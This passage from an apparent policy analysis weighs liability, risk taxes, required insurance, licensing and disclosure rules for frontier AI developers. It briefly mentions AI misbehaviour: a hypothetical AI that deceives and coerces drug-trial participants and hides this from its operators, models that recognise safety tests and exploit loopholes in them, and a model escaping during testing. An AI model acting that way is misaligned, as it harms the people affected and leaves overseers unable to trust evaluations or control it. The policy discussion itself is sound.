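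Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness was not the main distortion in the industry, because he had earlier argued that it was. He gives at least as much weight to other problems, including research that benefits rivals, a race for market share, and overconfident founders. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. That is an intuition about two executives, and evidence of how developers respond to large liabilities would make it more convincing.

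In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) says the core market failure is that developers impose risks on others without adequate incentives to account for them, and treats underfunded research and races as additional problems. Weil and Trout disagree less than it seems, because Trout mostly takes the liability rules as given and asks what else distorts a developer's choices, while Weil asks whether those rules cover the harm at all. For example, a company that could pay at most $20 billion may still ignore most of the harm from a $200 billion catastrophe, or may expect to win the lawsuit.

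### How much exposure would be enough

In the numerical example, raising safety spending from $50 million to $150 million lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400, a reduction of 1 in 400. The extra $100 million pays for itself only if 1/400 of the developer's exposure is more than $100 million, so the threshold is an exposure of $40 billion. The same calculation gives the other thresholds.

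| Developer's exposure | Safety spending it chooses |
|---|---|
| Less than $10 billion | $0 |
| $10 billion to $40 billion | $50 million |
| $40 billion to $500 billion | $150 million |
| More than $500 billion | $400 million |

A developer therefore does not need to face the full $200 billion loss to choose the best level for society. This supports Trout's conclusion for the largest companies, whose net assets are well above $40 billion.

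But a company's assets give it a reason to prevent harm only if it expects courts to make it pay. Suppose a company could pay the full $200 billion but expects only one in ten victims' lawsuits to succeed. It then expects to pay an average of $20 billion after a catastrophe, so it spends $50 million on safety. A company that is certain to lose in court but thinks its model is ten times safer than it is makes the same choice. The two effects multiply, so a company that expects half the lawsuits to succeed and believes the risk is half its true size acts as if it had $50 billion at stake, which is barely enough. For a large developer, then, victims' difficulty proving their cases and the developer's own optimism could matter more than a shortage of money.

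### When regulation has the advantage over liability

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four general criteria for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability works best when companies know more than officials do and can pay for the harm they cause. Regulation works better when a company's assets are too small to cover the harm or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully, because a regulator can act before anyone gets hurt.

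Developers may be unable to pay for a catastrophe caused by frontier AI, and they may escape lawsuits over it. Both possibilities favor regulation over liability. Developers also understand their own models and costs better than officials do, which favors liability. That advantage is smaller than in most industries, because developers do not know how likely a catastrophe is.

Administrative costs also usually favor liability, because courts get involved only after an injury, while a regulator has to supervise even companies that never hurt anyone. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so supervising them would be cheap compared with the possible losses. Shavell's conditions therefore favor regulating the largest risks in advance and leaving smaller, more traceable harms to liability. Shavell expected that the best policy would often combine the two.

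### Risk taxes

A risk tax would charge a developer in advance for the harm its model could be expected to cause. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. In the numerical example, the tax would equal the expected harm, so the developer would face the full cost to society and spend $150 million. Because the government would collect the money before any harm occurred, the tax would work even for a catastrophe that left no functioning courts.

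Like tradable permits, a tax on AI risk would require an agreed way to measure that risk, and none exists. Weil favors taxes for climate change, where a particular flood is hard to trace to a particular power plant. He prefers liability for AI because he expects its harms to be easier to trace than its risks are to measure in advance. Officials could tax computing power instead of risk, but two developers that trained equally large models would then pay the same amount, even if one had spent $150 million on safety and the other nothing.

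Trout has proposed that the government act as the insurer of last resort for AI and charge premiums based on risk, which would amount to a tax of this kind. But Trout notes that the National Flood Insurance Program has had trouble setting its prices, and that the federal programs for terrorism and nuclear accidents charge essentially flat rates. AI risk would be harder to price than flood risk, because insurers have long records of floods.

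Even a well-measured tax may work worse than a direct limit. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman compared a regulator who sets a price and lets companies choose how much to do with one who fixes the amount directly. Neither regulator knows the companies' costs exactly. Weitzman approximated the advantage of a price over a fixed amount as σ²(c − b)/2c², where σ² is the regulator's uncertainty about costs, c is how steeply the cost of each additional unit rises, and b is how steeply its benefit falls. A price works better when c is larger than b. When c is small, a slight mistake in the price leads companies to do far too much or far too little.

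For AI safety, b might be large. Security that keeps out nearly every thief may be worth little if one determined group can still steal the model, and in that case a binding standard would be better than a tax. But nobody has measured either slope for frontier AI. Uncertainty about the harm does not settle the choice either, because in Weitzman's basic model it affects both approaches equally unless it is correlated with uncertainty about costs. In the numerical example, a tax would tolerate large errors, since the developer would still spend $150 million if officials put the cost of a catastrophe anywhere between $40 billion and $500 billion.

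*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) identifies a different weakness in taxes that appears when developers and regulators disagree about the danger. In its model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone at once, or first test it on a limited number of users and then decide whether to release it widely. Larger tests are more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. If v is the net benefit to each user, h is the expected harm that one more user causes to each household, and N is the number of households, society gains from a full release only if v is at least N × h. But a developer that suffers none of the harm will release any system that people are willing to buy.

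Guerreiro and colleagues first consider a tax equal to the harm that actually occurs, which has the same effect as full liability. This tax works perfectly if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but an optimistic developer expects to owe little and releases the system too widely.

They then consider a tax set in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm. This makes the developer pay for harm it does not expect, but an optimistic developer still tests on more people than the regulator would, because it thinks the test will probably end in a profitable release. To correct this, the regulator would have to charge optimists more, which would give every developer a reason to pretend to be a pessimist. A single tax rate generally cannot produce the right size of test for every developer.

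Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax that took all of a developer's revenue whenever the developer departed from the regulator's plan would avoid the problem. Such a tax is effectively a ban, so their argument counts against ordinary fixed-rate taxes. The argument is much weaker if developers know more about the risk than regulators do and the two sides mostly agree.

### Strict liability and punitive damages

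Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Weil prefers this to negligence because courts usually judge reasonable care by established practice, and nobody yet has an established way to make very capable models safe. If a court in the numerical example decided that $50 million of safety spending was reasonable, a developer that spent that much would owe nothing after a catastrophe and have no financial reason to spend more. Strict liability would give it a reason to keep looking for better methods, and would spare courts from deciding what a careful AI developer should have done.

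Strict liability reduces what victims must prove, but they must still show that the developer's model caused their injury. It also does not give the developer more money to pay damages. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability could greatly raise what potential victims pay to insure themselves against injury, and leave them worse off if the gain in safety is worth less than that added cost. This objection is stronger for everyday accidents than for catastrophes, where a small gain in safety could be worth a great deal.

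For harms too large to compensate, Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. A jury would award them when a model causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which makes the expected harm $2 billion. Divided among the participants, this would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages along with the $100,000 in compensation.

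Current law makes such an award difficult. Courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. He thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the malice or recklessness requirement, but a state legislature cannot change the constitutional limit.

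An award of $2 billion gives the developer the right incentive only if every deployment this risky leads to a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion, and it would again be unclear whether the developer could pay. Weil acknowledges that his plan fails if small accidents rarely come before large ones, or if the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents do little to prevent catastrophes. He doubts that either is likely.

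Chen and Hua's *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. In their model, raising liability for ordinary losses above the actual harm can improve outcomes when a company's research makes its AI safer in general. When the research would reduce extreme risk specifically, liability cannot produce the efficient result, and regulation that limits the risk can do better. A developer would face much the same choice between reducing everyday errors and improving protection against pathogen design.

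Liability can also discourage developers from learning about the dangers. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for lawsuits over frontier AI, but warns that the threat of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose poorly understood risks, even though the public depends on them to discover those risks. He calls this effect perverse and wants government bodies or neutral experts to evaluate models before harm occurs. Weil's punitive damages might make the problem worse, since a developer's own estimate of a catastrophe would help the jury set the award.

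### Required insurance

A company that cannot pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one, so insurance would change its behavior only if the law required coverage. The premium turns a possible future loss into a certain present cost, which a developer can lower by taking more care if the insurer can observe that care. The premium also depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk, which helps when developers are too optimistic.

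The best evidence concerns environmental damage. Trout cites strong evidence that companies unable to pay for such damage take less care. Trout also cites a 2019 study by the economist Judson Boomhower, which found that requiring Texas oil and gas producers to carry insurance improved their environmental record. That result may not carry over to AI, because insurers have seen many leaking wells but no AI catastrophes.

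Suppose the law required a developer with no exposure of its own to buy $20 billion of insurance at a price equal to the insurer's expected payout. The developer would then act like the one with $20 billion of exposure and spend $50 million on safety instead of nothing, which would save society $950 million. To get the developer to spend $150 million, the law would have to require more than $40 billion of coverage, twice what Trout thinks the market can provide for one company.

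Less coverage than that is available today. Trout expects that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and insurers are adding exclusions for AI. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) therefore proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money that goes to victims if a defined disaster occurs, and the developer would pay the investors interest that falls as its safety record improves. Reti runs a startup that measures AI risk, so he too has a commercial interest in the idea.

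Reti and Weil estimate that five major developers could together support $350 million to $500 million of coverage initially, and perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion within some years. Even $5 billion for a single developer would be below the $10 billion at which the developer in the numerical example starts to spend anything. The bonds could have a stronger effect than this suggests, because Reti and Weil expect investors to charge five to seven times the expected loss. If that price closely followed the developer's safety, $5 billion of bonds would affect its choices about as much as $25 billion to $35 billion of exposure. The developer would then spend $50 million, but not $150 million.

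Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities. A developer without a policy or enough capital of its own could not deploy its model, so insurers would decide who may operate. Trout prefers a narrower requirement, under which a few major developers would get catastrophe coverage from one specialized insurer, ideally one they own. He expects this insurer to do more good through inspections, shared safety rules and research than through the premiums it charges. It would have no competitors to undercut it, but an agency would have to make sure its owners did not use it to keep new developers out.

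### Standards and licenses

A binding standard does not depend on what a developer can pay, whether victims can sue, or what the developer believes about the risk. In the numerical example, an agency could require $150 million of precautions. If it overestimated the danger and required $400 million, society would lose $150 million compared with the best choice, less than the $400 million it loses when a developer spends only $50 million. That supports leaning toward caution, although these figures leave out the benefits people would lose if the cost delayed a useful model or kept it off the market.

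Officials do not know which precautions work. Weil argues that rules are good at making companies adopt established practices and bad at getting them to discover new ones. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that regulators start with broad principles, such as a duty to make models safe and secure, closely oversee how developers meet them, and add more specific rules as knowledge improves. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators can judge those practices better than they can write them. An agency with too few experts to judge a developer's safety plan would get little from this approach.

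Licensing goes further, because a developer may not proceed until the government agrees. Guerreiro and colleagues offer an economic argument for approving each model in two stages. The regulator allows a full release if the risk is low. If the risk is high, it limits the first release to a test of a certain size and uses the results to approve the model for everyone or order its withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know what developers believe, because all of them are at least as optimistic as the regulator and would want a test at least that large. The policy also works when a developer could not pay for the harm.

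Developers sometimes stage their releases even when no rule requires it. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely. Voluntary tests like this belong in an agency's baseline.

The proposal would help an agency argue that an approval process is "indispensable", as OMB's presumption against entry controls requires, because it explains why a tax or liability might fail. But the result depends on two assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator who was far too pessimistic would block useful models and count that as a success. They also assume that harm grows with the number of users, which makes a small test relatively safe. A model that is stolen, or that escapes during testing, could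 do its full damage before the public has used it. To guard against this, the government would have to review a model before the developer finished training it or used it internally, when there is the least evidence about what it can do.

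## Missing and one-sided information about model safety

A staged release is useful because nobody knows exactly how harmful a new model is until people use it. People call this a lack of information about AI safety, and they use the same phrase when a developer knows of a danger but doesn't disclose it. The two problems need different remedies, because a law can make a developer publish only what it already knows.

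An agency that blames poor information also has to say who lacks it, because that determines what anyone could do with it:

- Buyers may know less than the developer. A bank that licenses a coding agent usually can't see the developer's internal tests. If it could, it might pay less or buy from someone else.
- Regulators may know less than the developer. With better information, officials could set a standard, delay a release or prepare a defense.
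- The exposed public may know less than the developer. People who might catch an engineered disease can vote, protest or sue, but most of them have no purchase to withhold.
- Nobody may know. Even the developer cannot be sure that a safeguard will hold against an attack that no one has tried.

Developers seem to know a good deal that others don't. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described an October report on the companies' work toward self-improving AI as a rare look at the subject. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies said that AI companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The letter was part of a campaign for stricter rules, and outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

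### Akerlof's market for lemons

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how buyers' ignorance can drive good products off the market. In his example, sellers of used cars know how good their cars are, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars for sale.

Suppose the quality of cars, x, ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x thousand dollars and a buyer values it at 1.5x thousand, so every car should be sold. But at a price of p thousand dollars, only owners who value their cars at p thousand or less will sell. The average car for sale has quality p/2, so it is worth only 0.75p thousand dollars to a buyer. Above $2,000 every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only $1,500 to a buyer. Buyers always value the average car for sale at less than its price, so nobody trades.

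Akerlof's cars have a fixed quality, while a developer can decide how safe to make its model. The result is similar, though. If customers cannot tell a careful developer's model from a careless developer's, they will pay the same for both, and the careful developer cannot recover what it spends on safety.

Akerlof's buyers would pay for quality if they could see it, because they will drive the car. The bank with the coding agent is in the same position, since it would suffer if the agent corrupted its records. Akerlof's model does not explain why a developer would neglect a danger to people who never buy its products.

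Akerlof noted that markets partly solve this problem with guarantees, brand names and licenses. These work better when buyers eventually learn how good the product is. A driver soon finds out that a car is bad, but a customer learns very little about a model's safety from its not yet having caused a catastrophe. In the numerical example, a model with no safety spending has a 99 percent chance of never causing one, and a model with $150 million of safety spending has a 99.75 percent chance, so a developer could sell either for years and keep an excellent reputation.

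### What an agency would have to show

OMB wants evidence that existing information is inadequate, and developers already publish quite a lot. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. In October 2026 the White House and some leading companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

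An agency would have to count all of this in its baseline. It could argue that voluntary publication is still inadequate because each company decides what to include and can change its commitments at will. Its case would be stronger if it compared what companies had published with what later came out through incidents, inspections or whistleblowers, and found that important facts were regularly missing. That would be evidence of a significant failure.

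OMB thinks a government rating system, one kind of informational remedy, may work even if companies can choose whether to use it, since those that score well have a reason to advertise their scores. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how disclosure could spread. Once the best company publishes its score, buyers think less of the companies that stay silent. The best of those then gains by publishing too, and this repeats until only the worst company has no reason to publish. The argument assumes that companies can prove their scores cheaply and that buyers care about what the scores measure.

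In testimony to Congress on behalf of OMB, Aitken (2007) gave nutrition labels on packaged food as his example of regulation that a lack of information can justify. Buyers care about what they eat, and the person who reads the label is usually the one who will eat the food or someone close to that person.

OMB also warns that informational remedies have drawbacks that agencies easily overlook. People may ignore or misread what a company discloses, and the company may put too much effort into whatever it has to report. For example, a developer that competed on published scores from a test of bioweapons knowledge might neglect to protect its model from theft.

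### Why informing buyers would not be enough

Suppose customers in the numerical example would bear 1 percent of the $200 billion loss, or $2 billion, and the developer would bear none of it. Spending the first $50 million on safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. That reduction is worth $10 million to customers (1/200 of $2 billion). Even if they knew the risk exactly and paid the developer the full $10 million, the developer would lose $40 million. It would therefore still spend nothing, although the first $50 million would prevent $1 billion of expected harm to society.

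Customers would have to bear at least 5 percent of the harm before they would pay for the first $50 million of safety spending, and at least 20 percent before they would pay to raise that spending to $150 million. These figures may be too low, because a customer who would suffer in the catastrophe whether or not it bought the model has no reason to pay extra for a safer one.

Supporters of disclosure often expect it to make companies compete on safety. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that transparency gives companies an incentive to "race to the top" on safety and privacy. Companies may well compete on privacy, since customers want it for themselves. But most of the reward for reducing catastrophic risk would have to come from someone other than the customer.

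Disclosure has sometimes protected outsiders. Since the late 1980s, US factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public inventory. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that listed companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the EPA first released the figures. Reported releases fell by almost half over the next decade, although other regulations and changes in how companies counted may explain part of the drop. Neighbors, journalists and investors could compare factories by the pounds of chemicals they released, but AI developers have no similar unit for reporting how dangerous a model is.

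The evidence that disclosure reduces harm is uncertain even where customers bear the harm themselves. In 2003, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 percent after Los Angeles County required restaurants to display hygiene grades. Daniel Ho and two colleagues reexamined the data in 2019 and traced much of the apparent effect to a salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions before the grades were introduced.

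### Information for insurers, courts and regulators

The same facts can be worth much more to someone who can charge the developer or stop it. Suppose the developer with no exposure has to buy $20 billion of insurance. If the insurer could not observe how much the developer spent on safety, the premium would not depend on that spending, and the developer would spend nothing. If an audit let the insurer observe it, spending $50 million would cut the premium from $200 million to $100 million, so the developer would do it. In this example, neither the audit nor the insurance would have any effect alone.

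Records can help a court in a similar way. A developer that expects only one in ten victims to win in court spends $50 million, even if it could pay the full $200 billion. If test records and incident reports raised that share to one in four, the developer would have $50 billion at stake and spend $150 million. Confidential reports to a regulator would help less if the victims never saw them.

Officials can also act on a warning without changing the developer's behavior. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes sending the results of dangerous-capability tests to people who can respond, so they have time to coordinate and develop countermeasures. For example, a health agency that learned early about a model's skill with pathogens could ask companies that make DNA to screen orders more carefully.

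Investors can also put pressure on a developer. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, argue that investors lack useful information about AI. They propose a separate item in securities filings for AI incidents and want large private companies to report publicly as well. But investors can lose no more than they put in, so they care about a catastrophe only as far as it would cost the company. Better information might make a developer take its potential losses more seriously, but it would not increase them.

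### Overconfident developers

A developer may know more about its model than anyone else and still misjudge the danger. OMB discusses how people misjudge rare disasters mostly with consumers in mind, but the same reasoning applies to the people who run AI companies, as does OMB's demand for careful documentation.

Expertise does not prevent this kind of error. NASA had better data than anyone about the space shuttle before Challenger broke apart in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

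In the numerical example, a developer that expects to pay for all the harm will spend $150 million unless it underestimates the danger by a factor of more than five. It spends $50 million if the factor is between five and twenty, and nothing if the factor is higher. NASA's managers underestimated the danger by a factor of more than a thousand.

The evidence about AI developers is less direct. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, so they don't think the technology is harmless. But they could still overestimate their own companies' ability to control it.

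Overly optimistic risk estimates could also drive releases without any psychological bias. Suppose several developers each estimate the risk of releasing a similar model, and their errors are honest and random. The developer with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release, and its estimate is probably too low. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). An agency that looks only for executives with poor judgment could miss it.

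The agency could document overconfidence by having developers record, before each release, how often they expect their safeguards to fail, and later comparing these predictions with what happened. If a company's safeguards failed ten times as often as it had predicted, that would be good evidence that it was overconfident about ordinary failures, and weaker evidence that it was overconfident about catastrophes.

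Disclosure would do little to correct the error, because an overconfident developer will honestly publish a risk estimate that is too low. An insurer's premium, an independent test or a binding standard would do more, because each relies on someone else's judgment, though that judgment can also be wrong. OMB warns that a vivid disaster may seem more likely than it is, and this applies to regulators and campaigners as much as to the public.

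### Ways to get the information

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that many proposed AI rules do not match the harm they are supposed to prevent, or would be impossible to carry out. They assess disclosure, registration, licensing and audits on whether companies have the technical means to comply and whether agencies could run the system.

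Disclosure is the easiest kind of regulation to start. An agency can ask for all "relevant" information without understanding how developers build models, and legislators who disagree about a ban may still agree on transparency. Checking the answers is harder because it takes technical expertise, and Guha and colleagues note that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022. They add that disclosure works in securities markets partly because shareholders can sue over false statements, analysts interpret the filings, and investors can easily sell. Someone at risk from a model they have never used has little of this help. Publishing a model's capabilities might also spur rivals to catch up.

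Under registration, developers report to the government instead of the public. Officials can then learn who is building what, but Guha and colleagues caution that the criteria for registering may not correspond to risk. They think audits could be effective but expensive, and they found no agency in 2024 with the resources to conduct them. Private auditors may not be independent, since a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one.

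*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, gives good evidence on this from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories polluted less. An AI regulator could assign and pay auditors the same way, but it would have more trouble checking their results, because nobody can measure a model's safety as reliably as the smoke from a chimney.

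American developers may soon provide more evidence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. In August, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) said that there was not yet a healthy market for independent verification and proposed that government examiners do the verification at first. Under this proposal, if private auditors joined later, developers would pay them through a fund the regulator controlled.

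Guha and colleagues recommend rules that address gaps in knowledge about new risks, such as adverse event reporting. Doctors and drug companies already report the side effects of medicines this way. The table compares these tools and the standard tests that OMB suggests.

| Tool | Who learns from it | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Anyone who reads it | Customers bear the harm and can buy something else | Nobody may check it, and outsiders may be unable to act on it |
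| Registration | Regulators | Officials do not know who is developing powerful models | Thresholds may cover the wrong models |
| Independent audit | The auditor and whoever receives the report | Insurers or regulators need to verify a developer's claims | It is costly, and the auditor may depend on the developer |
| Standard test | Anyone who sees the scores | Models are hard to compare | Developers may prepare for the test and neglect other dangers |
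| Incident reporting | Regulators and, if they share it, other developers | Small failures give warning of larger ones | It comes after the failure, and a catastrophe may come without warning |

### Making developers reveal their risk

A dangerous developer has a strong incentive to make its reports look like a safe developer's. Roland Fryer, a Harvard economist, argued in *The Economics of Regulating AI* (2026) that uniform rules, such as New York's, create paperwork without showing regulators which companies are risky. He would let each company choose between two sets of rules. It could give a certified auditor full access in return for lighter duties, or keep its secrets and accept strict liability, with penalties that matched the full cost to society. The audit should appeal to safe companies and deter dangerous ones, so the regulator could learn something from each company's choice.

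Suppose two developers would each owe $20 billion under strict liability if their model caused a catastrophe. One model has a 1 in 400 chance of causing one and the other has a 1 in 100 chance, so the developers' expected payments are $50 million and $200 million. If an audit costs $30 million and the penalty for failing it is more than $200 million, the safer developer will choose the audit and the riskier one will choose liability.

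The plan fails if liability would cost developers nothing, because safe and risky developers would then both choose it and the regulator could not tell them apart. To make the plan work for catastrophic risk, the government would have to require developers that chose liability to hold enough capital or insurance. The plan also assumes that developers know how risky their models are and that auditors can assess that risk accurately. A developer that overestimated its model's safety would choose the audit and might fail it, which would be useful if the auditor was right.

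The RISE Act, a 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, offers a similar trade. Developers that publish certain information about their models would get protection from some lawsuits over professional use. In VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which advised on the bill, objected that a company could accept liability and keep its specifications secret. Fryer's plan would make that choice expensive, but under the RISE Act the company would face only the liability it already had, which may be small compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

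### What current laws and proposals assume

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is based mainly on the assumption that the public and the state know too little about model safety. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires large AI companies to report on their safety standards and catastrophic risks (Faegre Drinker, *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments*, 2025). They must publish a safety framework, and they generally have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. They must also send that office summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally.

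The legislature found that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. A federal agency could make much the same argument under the Circular if it had evidence of the gaps.

The act lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework, but it does not set a minimum level of safety. The threat of a fine makes a published promise slightly more believable. In the numerical example, a developer with no exposure that broke a promise to spend $50 million on safety would still be $49 million better off after paying one maximum fine.

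New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, originally treated harm to outsiders as the main problem. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and followed California's law closely. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Americans for Responsible Innovation counted three states with laws of this kind by August 2026, and complained that the laws do not guarantee that a developer's framework is adequate.

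A 2024 proposal from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which never became a final rule, would have required quarterly reports from companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations or owned very large computing clusters. The Bureau argued that the government itself needed to know whether the defense industry could rely on these models and whether their developers could protect them from theft and misuse. Under the Circular, this rationale is closer to a compelling public need than to a market failure, so the Bureau did not have to show that customers were poorly informed.

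In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the government more information about how companies use AI to develop new models. Under the group's August blueprint, developers would file confidential quarterly reports on matters including the share of their computing that goes to autonomous research and how much of the output people check. They would have four business days to report a major change. These duties would apply to companies that had begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

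The blueprint argues that automated research could speed up every other danger, and that human oversight shrinks as automation grows. Both arguments depend on developers being able to see changes that regulators can't. The group also wants evidence on whether AI that improves AI will lead to runaway progress or stall. Developers hold much of that evidence, but they may not know the answer. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how far this automation could go. The proposal has no legal force. Because it would not penalize developers for truthful reports, companies should be more willing to look for problems.

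Some bills in Congress focus on consumers instead. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) says that the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have companies tell consumers and the Federal Trade Commission about a model's training data, training methods and capabilities. Gold (2026) reported in September on a Senate measure that the Commission would also enforce, in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. According to Alston & Bird, the House bill exempts fully open-source models. The exemption makes some sense if the aim is to inform buyers, who can inspect such models or hire someone who can, but less sense for catastrophic risk, because a developer cannot take back a freely available model that turns out to be dangerous.

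### When nobody has the information

Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model behaved well only because it recognized the test, its developer could publish the score accurately and still mislead itself and others about the model's safety.

Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is more worrying than the situation in 2024, when Guha and colleagues thought the added risk was still unclear and showed that Wikipedia offered pointers similar to a chatbot's. But such tests do not measure the danger, so regulators who read the published results learn that the developer is uncertain but not how likely a catastrophe is.

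Experience with released models cannot soon supply the missing information about safety. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of catastrophe from releasing a certain kind of model is at most 1 in 400, someone would have to observe about 1,200 comparable releases without a catastrophe. Developers will not release that many comparable models, and each new generation differs from the last.

If a law requires a precise probability that developers cannot estimate, they will guess. Guha and colleagues raise the same concern about federal guidelines that call for developers to outline a project's potential impacts in advance, since developers may not know which impacts are likely or how serious they would be. An agency would learn more by asking which tests a developer ran, how hard the testers tried to make the model fail, and which dangers they could not rule out.

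A regulator would still have to decide what to do before the evidence was complete. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because acting early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave people exposed to harm. Requiring developers to run existing tests and limiting a model's first release would each produce some of the missing knowledge. Neither would provide a test that a model cannot recognize or a reliable way to predict when a safeguard will fail, so someone would have to pay for the research to develop those methods.

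## Safety research as a public good

Researchers might need years to invent a test that a model cannot recognize as a test, but once they publish the method, every developer can use it for free. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to do the work. Such knowledge is a public good. OMB lists public goods under externalities and gives basic scientific research as an example.

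### Which safety work qualifies

The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, defines a public good as one that nobody can withhold from users who have not paid and that is not depleted by use. A published method for working out why a model gave a certain answer meets both conditions. Once Anthropic publishes a paper, it cannot keep Google from using it, and Google's use does not leave less for everyone else.

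Much of what developers spend on safety does not produce a public good, because they can limit most of the benefit to those who pay. If a company makes its coding agent less likely to delete files, the benefit goes mainly to its paying customers. A company can also keep a training method secret, at least until employees take it to a rival.

Tests of models are harder to classify. Anyone can copy a method for building a test, but the questions become less useful once published, because a model that has seen the answers during training will score well whatever its real abilities. So testers often keep their best questions secret. Publication can also do harm, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge might show a terrorist what to ask.

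| Kind of work | Can its producer exclude people who do not pay? | Does use deplete it? | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods for testing or understanding models | No | No | Governments and charities |
| Secret test questions | Yes | Yes, if they leak into training data | Governments or groups of developers |
| Shared computers for testing | Yes | Yes, when demand is high | Users, through fees |
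| Reliability of one company's product | Mostly | No | Customers |
| Unpublished training methods | Mostly, until rivals learn them | No | The company |

An agency's case that research is underfunded is strongest for the published methods in the first row. The claim would be easy to refute if the agency grouped all of this work together as "AI safety research" and called the whole category underfunded.

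### Why developers may spend too little

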